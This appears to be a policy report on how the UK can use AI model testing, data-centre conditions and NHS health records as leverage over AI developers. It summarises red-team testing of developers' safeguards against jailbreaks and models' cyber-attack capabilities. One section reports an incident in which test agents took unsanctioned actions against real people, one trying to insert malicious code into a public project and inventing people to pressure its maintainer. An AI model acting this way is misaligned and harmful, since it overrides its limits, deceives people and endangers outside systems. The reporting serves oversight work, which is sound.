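| More than a dozen reports on safeguards against biological misuse | OpenAI | Changed the product, its enforcement of bans and the training of its filters |

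OpenAI says some of the reports led to each kind of change, but not whether it fixed every weakness. It also points out that AISI had help no real attacker would have, such as having the banning system switched off, so criminals might never have found some of these flaws. But AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they succeeded.

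New models and dangers need new tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's testers got OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips after about six hours of work.

### The Mythos evaluation

In April 2026 AISI measured how well Claude Mythos Preview could attack computer systems. Some tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

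A harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

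With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, assuming the attempts were independent. The simulated networks also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would defeat good defences. This conclusion was more modest than some of the alarm about Mythos suggested, but it still gave governments without access a reason to act. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs.

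### The Kimi K3 assessment

Testing works differently when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint results on 23 July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model |
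|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 | – |
| Flaws in Chrome's V8 engine exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average | – |
| Overall score on the same V8 flaws | 32% | – | 24% |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the figures compare what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot's hosting setup limited the testers to a few evaluations.

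Although Kimi was well behind, it finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos became the first model to do so. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI could then test the model without the company's permission, but Moonshot had no way to repair the copies people had downloaded. The assessment came only four days before the planned publication, so there would have been little time to negotiate even if the results had been worse.

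### The EU's slower route to Mythos

The European Commission can now demand access to a model, while AISI can only ask for it. Yet AISI published its first Mythos results in April, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, didn't get Mythos 5 until September, three months after selected partners did (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

This is weaker evidence that expertise works better than law than it appears, because the EU's powers weren't in force for most of that time and belong to the AI Office, not ENISA. Before they took effect, a Commission spokesman could only promise that the EU would secure access from August if it needed it, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed around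 the start of June to give ENISA access. The approaching deadline and a May letter from 30 members of the European Parliament may have encouraged it to agree.

Practical problems probably explain some of the remaining delay. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides still had to agree how to keep the model secure on European premises. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that they were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. AISI had worked with Anthropic for well over a year and presumably already had such arrangements in place. The June 2026 directive, which led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, may also have delayed the talks.

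OpenAI moved much faster under the same law. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had the model within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). So the developer's attitude seems to have mattered at least as much as anything the EU could offer or threaten.

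Comparing dates also doesn't show what each body received. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, and testing a version with its safeguards on would be much less informative. ENISA also got both models after other organisations were already using them, while AISI tries to get access before release.

The EU's bigger problem may be a shortage of testers. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the AI Office should be able to test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on what developers declare. Borrowing AISI's staff could help, but AISI's agreements with the companies might disqualify them as independent experts.

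### Whether findings change a release

AISI's findings have clearly changed what companies release, but there is much less evidence that they have changed release dates. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before it released GPT-5, and Anthropic had AISI test its filters before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Neither company describes postponing a launch because of what AISI found. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April, so AISI's published evaluation can't have caused that decision, although private discussions might have influenced it.

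The UK has secured early testing, but developers have no duty to act on the results. AISI could try to pressure a developer by reporting publicly that it had ignored a serious weakness. This would embarrass the developer, but AISI could lose access to the company's next model, so the threat is hard to believe unless the danger is grave. AISI may also soften its criticism to stay on good terms with developers. Its published work is somewhat reassuring, since AISI has named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when they behaved badly.

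What AISI learns may have more effect through British politics. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). AISI also wrote in the letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement on AI in 2027. But AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

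### When a developer refuses or allows too little time

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to give AISI the models until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. By then the models had been public for more than two weeks.

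In the meantime AISI could presumably test the public versions as a customer, but that wouldn't let it switch off the safeguards or get a weakness fixed before launch. The episode also shows how quickly *c*, the cost to the developer, can change. Normally *c* is some staff time and perhaps a short wait. Once the White House objected, it also included annoying the government that regulates the company at home, which better testers couldn't have offset.

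A developer can also grant access but leave too little time for testing. Mythos was still making progress in AISI's simulations when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A test that stops early will therefore tend to make a model look safer than it is. AISI can respond by stating how long it had and what it couldn't check, so the developer can't present a rushed test as a clean result. A clean outside verdict is one of the few things AISI can withhold from a developer without breaking off relations.

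### Other places to get a model tested

Developers have plenty of alternatives to middle-power governments for testing their models. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of being told. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the US federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced models. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR, a nonprofit evaluator, alongside AISI and CAISI. Developers can also pay private firms to test their models.

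All this raises *N*, what a developer can get elsewhere. Suppose AISI would find twelve serious weaknesses in a model and the company's other testers would find nine of those anyway (both figures are invented). AISI's offer is then worth only the three weaknesses the other testers would miss.

AISI has made itself easier to replace by giving its methods away. Several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free testing software. This is good for safety and probably worth the lost leverage. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British testing firms win business and to do more research on verification. Those roles would keep it useful if developers stopped cooperating, though they wouldn't give it early access to new models.

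### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

The access AISI values most is also the most dangerous to grant. In late July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of nineteen unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

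In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

AISI's own choices contributed. Some of the instructions wrongly led agents to conclude that the exercise had no solution within the rules, and nobody had told them how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI also had no live monitoring of the exercise. The first unsanctioned actions happened on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged the problem on 28 July. AISI then stopped everything within about an hour. It has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter internet controls, and has planned an outside review by METR.

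OpenAI (2026) says that AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the alarm. A government that wants developers to report within 72 hours will find that delay awkward to explain. OpenAI also announced a review of how it handles testers' requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. If the review leads to stricter conditions, AISI could lose some of the access that makes its tests informative. Competing testers can't easily benefit, though, because OpenAI disclosed a similar incident at Irregular, a private testing firm whose misconfigured system let a model break into a real website.

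### Sharing the lever with other countries

Most middle powers have no testing body as large as AISI. After the Mythos evaluation, technology secretary Liz Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI and that the UK would work on AI security with France, Germany, Canada and others. She added that this shouldn't be seen as weakening ties with Washington, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

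Australia signed an agreement with the UK in May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: sharing information and expertise, joint research, and support for the international network of AI safety institutes. The agreement should help Australia's new AI Safety Institute build expertise. But no developer is a party to it, so it gives Australia no right to test a model.

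The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The United States is also a member, at least formally. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the network's design isn't suited to political action, and suggests strengthening it so that members can share warnings and respond to crises together.

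Members could get more leverage by asking for access jointly. If ten institutes each wanted to test a model, the developer would have to arrange secure access and answer questions ten times. If one institute tested on behalf of all ten, the developer would have little more work than if it dealt with that institute alone, and a refusal would offend ten governments instead of one. The developer would have to let the testers share their results, and would probably want to restrict the details of any unfixed weakness. The governments would also need to agree beforehand on a joint response if the developer refused.

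## Setting conditions on data-centre sites and power

Developers have more trouble finding places to run their models than finding other people to test them. A large AI data centre holds thousands of chips and needs tens or hundreds of megawatts of electricity. The host country controls the land, the power and the permission to build.

The UK uses these powers to attract data centres to AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps companies build faster. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes the offer in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025).

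| What the host controls | Who decides in the UK | What the zones offer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning consent | The local council, though ministers can take over the decision | Expert help for councils and national policy in favour of data centres |
| Grid connection | Network operators, under the energy regulator's rules | Reserved capacity and up to five years less waiting |
| Electricity price | Ministers, through legislation | Up to £24 off each megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East |
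| Local property tax | National and devolved governments | English councils keep all the growth in business rates for 25 years |
| Land | Councils and ministers | Protection of neighbouring land for later expansion |

DSIT expects the English tax measure to bring a council £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site, which gives the council a reason to approve one. Scotland instead offers companies relief that could cut business rates on a new building to zero for its first twelve months, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Scotland’s first AI growth zone*.

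### Why a quick connection is scarce

A company can build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, but a British grid connection takes three to eight years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). The energy regulator, Ofgem, says the capacity of projects in the queue rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025. Envirotec's *Ofgem proposes grid connection fees to deter speculative data centre projects* (2026) reports 315 data-centre projects with requests totalling about 73 gigawatts. Britain's peak demand in 2025 was about 45 gigawatts.

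Many of these projects may never go ahead, but they hold places in the grid connection queue that others could use. In July 2026 Ofgem proposed charging large data centres between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. A company would get the money back once its site had power and lose it if it left the queue early.

A minister who can move a project up the queue for a grid connection can offer its owner something the owner can't simply buy. Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out the chips inside them, expected power at its site in Loughton, Essex, by the end of 2026, but then heard that the connection would not come until the 2030s. Microsoft, which had planned to rent 23,040 chips there, pulled out in October (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). It kept its contracts with Nscale in Norway,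 Portugal and the United States.

### Competing with other hosts

British industrial electricity costs more than four times as much as in the United States, Finland, Norway or Sweden, according to The Next Web. The zone discounts, which should start in April 2027, are small by comparison. If electricity cost £50 per megawatt-hour abroad and £200 in Britain (invented figures that match the fourfold gap), a 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would cost £131 million more to power in Britain. The Scottish discount would reduce that extra cost by at most £21 million, or about a sixth.

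Speed is the stronger part of the UK's offer, but other countries are fast too. At Sines in Portugal, workers had begun clearing land for a second building by April 2026, and Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* projects that the building will be running by September 2027. France announced 35 sites for AI data centres in February 2025.

This competition determines *N*, what a developer could get from the next-best country. A developer that could have power in Portugal in eighteen months will not concede much to the UK in return for cutting an eight-year wait to three. The UK has a stronger position where the work must stay in the country, for instance because a hospital or the armed forces won't send data abroad, but that market is much smaller.

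### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon explained why governments often changed their terms after foreign companies had invested, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a company opens a mine, it can take its money elsewhere, and nobody knows how much ore there is, so the host government offers low taxes and few conditions. Once the mine is running, the company can't move it, and the risk that justified the generous terms has gone. The host may also have learned how to run the mine itself. The original deal now looks too favourable to the company, so the host demands more.

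Mining and oil provide the best evidence for it. Chile raised its demands on the American copper companies Anaconda and Kennecott over many years, bought majority stakes in their largest mines in the late 1960s, and nationalised them in 1971. In 1970 Libya got higher payments from Occidental, an oil company that had few other sources of crude, and then used that deal to press the larger companies. Rich democracies do this too. When energy prices rose in 2022, the UK put an extra 25 percent tax on North Sea oil and gas profits, and it has since raised the rate to 38 percent.

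The theory works less well outside natural resources. In a 1987 study of manufacturing in developing countries, Stephen Kobrin found that host governments did not steadily gain power over foreign companies. A company that keeps bringing in new technology remains hard to replace.

Lorraine Eden, Stefanie Lenway and Douglas Schuler revised the theory in 2005. In their political bargaining model, a company and a government bargain repeatedly over particular policies, such as a tax or an import rule, instead of settling everything when the company arrives. The result depends on each side's goals, resources and constraints. A company can lobby, find local allies or threaten to cancel its next project, so its position may improve after it has invested.

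### Whether data centres fit the theory

Vernon's argument depends on the investor being unable to move its investment. A data centre's building and grid link can't move, but its chips can. Lenders treat chips as recoverable collateral, since Nscale (2026) borrowed $1.4 billion against them for sites in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. Chips also lose value quickly. Todorova, who writes for an investment firm, notes that much of this lending assumes chips stay useful for five to six years.

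The chips' falling value makes it easier for a company to leave at the end of that period, but it also makes interruptions expensive. A chip that sits idle for a year may lose a fifth of its value, whereas a copper company that stops work for a year still has its copper. A host government could therefore do a lot of damage with a short interruption.

The money at risk also has to belong to the company that the host government wants to influence, and developers often rent their computing capacity. Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion on capacity at Nscale's campus in West Virginia, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. When a site fails, the operator may lose far more than its tenant. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, describes Microsoft's exit from Loughton as a massive setback for Nscale,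 which was preparing to go public. Nscale had already lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $140.6 million. Pressure from the host could ruin a company in this position without affecting how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models.

Vernon also expected hosts to learn to manage without the investor. A state company can run a copper mine for decades, but a data centre without new chips will be out of date in a few years. The host therefore still depends on the operator, and on Nvidia, long after the building opens. However, a company that wants to expand usually needs more power and new permissions, which gives the host further chances to bargain.

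Finally, the host must be free to change its terms. Investment treaties often let a foreign company claim compensation if a state seizes its property or breaks specific promises. After Venezuela took over its oil projects in 2007, ConocoPhillips won an award of more than $8 billion. The UK has no such treaty with the United States, although an American company might invest through a country that has one with the UK. Nscale, as a British company, generally couldn't use a treaty against its own government. Companies can still sue over broken contracts, and a host that surprises one investor may have to offer the next one better terms. A government avoids most of these problems if it writes its conditions into the original agreement.

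### What is at stake in years 0, 2 and 5

OpenAI said its UK project would start with 8,000 chips and grow to 31,000. Epoch AI estimates that the first building at Sines, with 12,600 chips, cost $1.3 billion and provides 33 megawatts of power for computing. That is about 2.6 kilowatts and £76,000 per chip, including the building, at the exchange rate Ingham used. On that basis, a British site would need 21 megawatts and cost £605 million for the first 8,000 chips, rising to 81 megawatts and £2.3 billion for all 31,000.

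Ofgem says its proposed fee equals 2.5 to 7.5 percent of average project costs, which implies an average cost of £9.5 million per megawatt. This figure probably covers the building but not the chips, because the Sines building cost about three times as much per megawatt with its chips included.

Assume that the operator installs the first 8,000 chips in year 2 and the other 23,000 in year 4, and that each chip loses its value evenly over five years.

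| Year | Money that can't leave the site | Value of chips that could leave | Who would lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £19 million to £58 million in fees, if Ofgem adopts its proposal | None | The operator |
| 2 | £200 million | £410 million | The operator and its lenders |
| 5 | £770 million | £1.1 billion | The operator and its lenders |

If the developer only rents, none of this money is its own. It risks its deposit, any minimum rent it has promised and the cost of moving its work to another site. The lease determines how large these sums are, so an official should ask to see it before estimating *L*.

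In year 2 the operator has £410 million of chips, which lose nearly £7 million in value each month. If it had to leave, it would spend three months packing, shipping and reinstalling them, and would lose about £20 million in chip value, plus the rent. A safety term that cost less than that would be worth accepting, if the operator had the power to accept it and believed the host's threat. By year 5, with all 31,000 chips installed, an idle month would cost about £26 million.

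The fixed share could be lower than this. Nscale (2026) says it is investing €465 million in the second building at Sines, which will have 200 megawatts, and €230 million in shared infrastructure. If those sums cover the whole cost, the building and infrastructure come to only about €3.5 million per megawatt.

The host's own money can also get tied up in the project. Suppose the network company builds a connection for all 31,000 chips, but the second batch never arrives. By year 5 the first chips are worth only £160 million, and the site uses only a quarter of its 81-megawatt connection. The operator can then ask for better terms in return for using the rest.

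### What happened to Stargate UK

Stargate UK did not reach its second year. OpenAI announced it on 16 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, as a partnership with Nvidia and Nscale. Nscale would supply the computing capacity, and one of the sites was to be Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in a new AI Growth Zone. *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) said only that OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, meaning it would consider renting them, and that the number might later grow to 31,000.

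On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project. It said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The Next Web links "regulation" to copyright. The British government had wanted to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, but most respondents to its consultation opposed this, and the government delayed any change in the law.

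OpenAI may have had other reasons. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that the company was cutting its spending plans before going public. OpenAI might not have built anything even if the government had changed the copyright rules.

In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). People who knew about the preparations told the newspaper that the government had rushed Nscale and OpenAI into the partnership because it needed something big to announce (IT之家, 2026, *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址*). When the Guardian asked about the visit, OpenAI repeated its April statement, so the project was still on hold three months after the pause.

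The government had also said that the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption used a freedom of information request to find out where this figure came from. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), whose author advised on the group's report, states that it was the government's estimate of how much more investment the site would need to use its electricity supply, and that no company had committed the money.

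### How a promised investment becomes the developer's lever

OpenAI gained leverage over Britain from being able to withhold Stargate UK, because ministers had already presented hosting the project as a success and a cancellation would embarrass them. OpenAI had promised so little that it could pause the project and lose almost nothing, and it could name the policies it wanted changed. The political bargaining model explains this better than Vernon's theory, because the two sides were bargaining over energy and copyright policy before OpenAI had invested anything.

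A government also weakens its position when it announces how much data-centre capacity it needs. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that the UK requires 6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030 to protect its national interest. A developer that reads this can work out how reluctant ministers will be to reject a project.

Ministers can protect themselves by announcing a project only after the developer has made a commitment that it would lose money by abandoning. They could ask it to sign a lease with a minimum rent or to pay a deposit like the one Ofgem has proposed. Ofgem's deposit alone might not be enough, because the data-centre operator would pay it, and a developer that had only explored renting would still be free to leave.

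### Conditions that hosts have set

Australia published its conditions in March 2026, in *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*. The government wants companies to serve the national interest, support the move to clean energy, use water responsibly, create skilled jobs and strengthen local research. Proposals that meet these expectations get priority in federal approvals. The expectations are not law, and states make most planning decisions, so a state that badly wants a data centre could ask for less.

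The UK did this in the opposite order, describing the benefits of its zones in November 2025 and publishing the Data Centre Covenant on 28 October 2026. By then OpenAI had paused its project and Microsoft had left Loughton. The Covenant offers extra help, in the form of reserved grid connections and faster planning, to "strategic" data centres that meet five tests. They must help to lower electricity bills, invest in the local community, meet environmental standards, create jobs and strengthen Britain's security.

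A campaigner quoted in *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026) thinks the Covenant will do little to restrain data centres. But the government has not yet defined which sites count as strategic (Bot Mutiny, *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres*, 2026). This leaves officials some room to add terms. They could include the tenant's safety practices in the definition or write detailed rules under the security test.

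Neither Australia's five expectations nor the first four British tests concern how a developer evaluates or releases its models. This is partly because the ministries that write these conditions are responsible for growth, energy and industry, and the companies they meet want to build data centres. EuropeanPowell reports that businesses made up 79 percent of the organisations at British ministers' meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026.

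The United States is the clearest example of a host that attached a safety condition. In January 2025 President Biden ordered two federal departments to lease public land for AI data centres. Companies that built there would have had to protect their facilities and evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed on the sites. President Trump revoked the order that July. The order shows that a government can write model evaluations into a lease, but it doesn't prove that a middle power could get the same terms, because the US government could already regulate these developers at home.

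### Which conditions suit a site

Security is the most natural condition to set, because a data centre needs a copy of a model's weights to run the model. Protecting that copy from theft also helps people in other countries. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* lists theft of weights and damage by autonomous agents among the dangers to AI computing sites. The government has set up a research programme on secure sites that includes AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre.

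When working out what a condition would gain, the official still has to leave out what the law already requires. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to protect the weights from theft, so an EU host would gain mostly from a right to inspect the site. A British host could ask for both the protection and the inspections, though thieves could still steal the weights from a less secure site abroad.

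Incident reporting is also a suitable condition for a site. The government could require the operator to report within 72 hours if someone breaks in, or if an AI agent running there attacks outside systems. The developer needs to have the same duty, because operators often can't see what their tenants' models are doing.

A host government can also ask for computing time. Five percent of a 31,000-chip site would be 1,550 chips, which would cost about £117 million to provide from scratch. AISI could use them to study models with public weights, such as Kimi K3. The chips would make the developer's own models safer only if AISI used them for safety work, so the agreement should reserve them for that purpose.

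Testing before release is harder to impose as a condition on a site. The developer may train the model in another country and use the British site only to serve customers. If the tests would delay its worldwide launch, it will probably rent somewhere else. The condition is more realistic for a very large site that the developer needs for training, or for one that serves customers who must keep their data in the UK. American law can also apply to an American company's data centres abroad, so the White House could object to what the company shows British testers.

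### Writing the conditions into the offer

Officials can't attach AI safety conditions to every permission a data centre needs. In England, a planning condition must be relevant to planning and to the development. A council can limit noise from a data centre's cooling fans, but a court would probably reject a condition requiring tests of whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons. Electricity discounts and priority access to grid capacity are more promising, because the government already decides who qualifies. It may need to include safety in the legislation or licence rules that create these benefits.

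A British minister could proceed as follows:

1. Publish the safety terms before inviting bids, so that every company knows the cost when it compares sites.
2. Require the operator to rent large amounts of computing power only to developers that accept the terms.
3. Have the developer sign an agreement with the government as well, so that its duties continue if the operator is sold or goes bankrupt.
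4. Announce the project after both companies have signed and paid their deposits.
5. Release the power in stages. In the example above, the site would get 21 megawatts at first and the other 60 once inspectors had checked its security and the developer had met its reporting duties.

Releasing power in stages makes the threat to withhold it more credible. Ministers would hesitate to cut off a working data centre because doing so could disrupt hospitals or banks that use it. Refusing the next 60 megawatts would disrupt nobody who already depends on the site, and another company in the queue could use the power.

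The government plans to review the discount scheme in 2030, which gives it another chance to bargain. The Scottish Greens' *Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres* (2026) is one sign that some politicians would welcome the scheme's end, which makes a threat to withdraw the discount more credible. But the discount is worth only about £10 million a year to a 31,000-chip site in the North East. That could be enough to get a developer to accept inspections and report incidents promptly, but the developer would give up the discount rather than delay an important model.

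## Deciding whether to offer health records

A country with expensive electricity may still have data that companies want. In Britain the most obvious example is the medical records of the National Health Service (NHS), which the consultancy EY calls the largest single integrated health care provider in the world. The NHS follows almost the whole population from birth to death, whereas an American insurer often loses track of patients when they change jobs. A researcher with NHS records could in principle connect a childhood infection to a heart attack fifty years later.

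The NHS has no central database of patient records, and different organisations may store the same information in different systems and formats (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). Much of the records' value will exist only after somebody has paid to link them.

### Who needs them

Drug companies want health records to find patients for trials and learn who responds to a treatment. Medical software companies want them to train and check their products. It is less obvious that a frontier developer needs them for a general model, which can learn most of its medicine from textbooks, journals and websites.

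In the largest British experiment, researchers trained Foresight, a model that predicts what will happen to a patient next, on over 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, from about 57 million people, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. If each event took ten tokens to write down (a generous guess), that would be about 100 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion in 2024, so five years of a whole country's records would have added less than 1 percent. Meta had also built the general model underlying Foresight without the NHS. The researchers started from Llama 2, an earlier Meta model that anyone can download, as Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*.

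Records matter more for medical products, but companies can find substitutes. Delphi-2M, another prediction model, estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its developers trained it on data from 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research study, and tested it on data from 1.9 million Danes without changing it, according to *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026). So a company can make substantial progress with data from well under 1 percent of the British population, and can use Danish records for some of the same purposes. The NHS's advantage is greatest for rare diseases and small minority groups, where smaller datasets contain too few cases.

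The case for data as leverage is that AI will only ever be as useful as the datasets behind it, and that middle powers own some of the best datasets. guywj, in *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, complains that most policy documents making this case are "evasively vague" about which data they mean. For health records, the most likely buyers are companies with a medical product to sell. A frontier developer may be one of them, but it will judge the offer by that product's profits, which are probably a small part of its business.

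### Getting records released lawfully

A minister can't simply hand over NHS records. A lawful release in England involves roughly these steps:

1. Find out who controls the data. Each GP practice is the legal controller of its own patients' records and decides what to share, as Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*. Hospitals control theirs, and NHS England controls the national collections.
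2. Establish a legal basis. Data protection law requires a general ground for using personal data and a further one for health data. Doctors also owe patients a separate duty of confidentiality. They can usually assume that a patient agrees to sharing for his or her own treatment. For research they need explicit consent, special approval under the NHS Act 2006, or data that doesn't identify anyone.
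3. Apply the opt-outs. Patients can refuse to let the NHS use their confidential information for research and planning. The national opt-out doesn't generally cover data that can't identify them, so people who have opted out may still be in a de-identified dataset.
4. Approve the project and the people, and decide where they will work.

The second and third steps depend on whether de-identified records are still personal data. By the account of medConfidential (2025), which campaigns for medical privacy, NHS England holds that its processing of records on more than 57 million people involves no personal data, because it has replaced the details that identify them. The group has complained to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. A few dates can be enough to identify somebody. A woman's colleagues may know when she had her two children and when she broke her wrist,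 and perhaps nobody else in the country has the same three dates. If the regulator or a court ruled that a particular dataset was personal data, a deal that assumed otherwise could collapse.

The Health Bill of May 2026 proposes a Single Patient Record that would combine a person's GP, hospital, mental health and social care information. Ali, a trainee GP, objects that this would move control from clinicians to politicians. That shift would also make the records easier to bargain with, since a minister would need fewer people's agreement.

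### Lending access instead of giving copies

In a secure data environment, approved researchers run their analyses on computers that the NHS controls. NHS England told Digital Health that researchers can take results out only after NHS staff have checked that nobody could use them to identify a patient (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The records and any model trained on them stay in the environment.

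Granting access to health records one year at a time, rather than handing over a copy, lets the government use the same leverage repeatedly. Suppose a company values access at £15 million a year and in return has accepted a safety term that costs it £5 million a year (both figures are invented). The company has a reason to keep its promise every year if the NHS can refuse to renew access. With a copy, it could break the promise in the second year and still have the data. The government could sue, but it would struggle to show what a trained model had learned from the records.

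The environment has to prevent people from taking copies of the data, though. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* says that UK Biobank's supposedly safe platform had a function for downloading all the data, and that many copies leaked online. A leaked copy is worse for bargaining than a sold one, because the state gets nothing in return.

Secure access is also much less attractive to a frontier developer. To train its best model on NHS records, OpenAI would have to put the model's weights on NHS computers and leave the improved version there. The NHS couldn't safely release that version because a large trained model may contain patient data in a form that nobody can check, as medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). Requiring secure access therefore preserves the government's leverage but removes most of its value in bargaining over general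 models.

Testing is a more realistic offer. A company could run a finished medical product on the records to predict the outcomes of past patients, and receive only the product's score. A good score could help the company persuade hospitals and regulators that the product works.

### What the records are worth

The best-known valuation comes from EY's *Realising the value of health care data*, published in 2019. It used two methods, which answer different questions.

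| Method | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare past sales of patient data and the value of companies that own such data | Usually under £100 a record, or £1,000 to £5,000 with genetic and other detailed data; several billion pounds in total | A company's price also reflects its staff, software and customers |
| Add up what the NHS, patients and the economy could gain from using the data | £9.6 billion a year | The NHS has to link the records and then change how it treats people |

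EY's *How we can place a value on health care data* gives market prices of up to £100 per record. If a buyer paid £100 for every one, 55 million records would be worth £5.5 billion. But buyers usually want enough cases to answer a question, and would pay much less for the fifty-millionth record than for each of the first million. On the same basis, the 100,000 genomes that EY counted would fetch between £100 million and £500 million.

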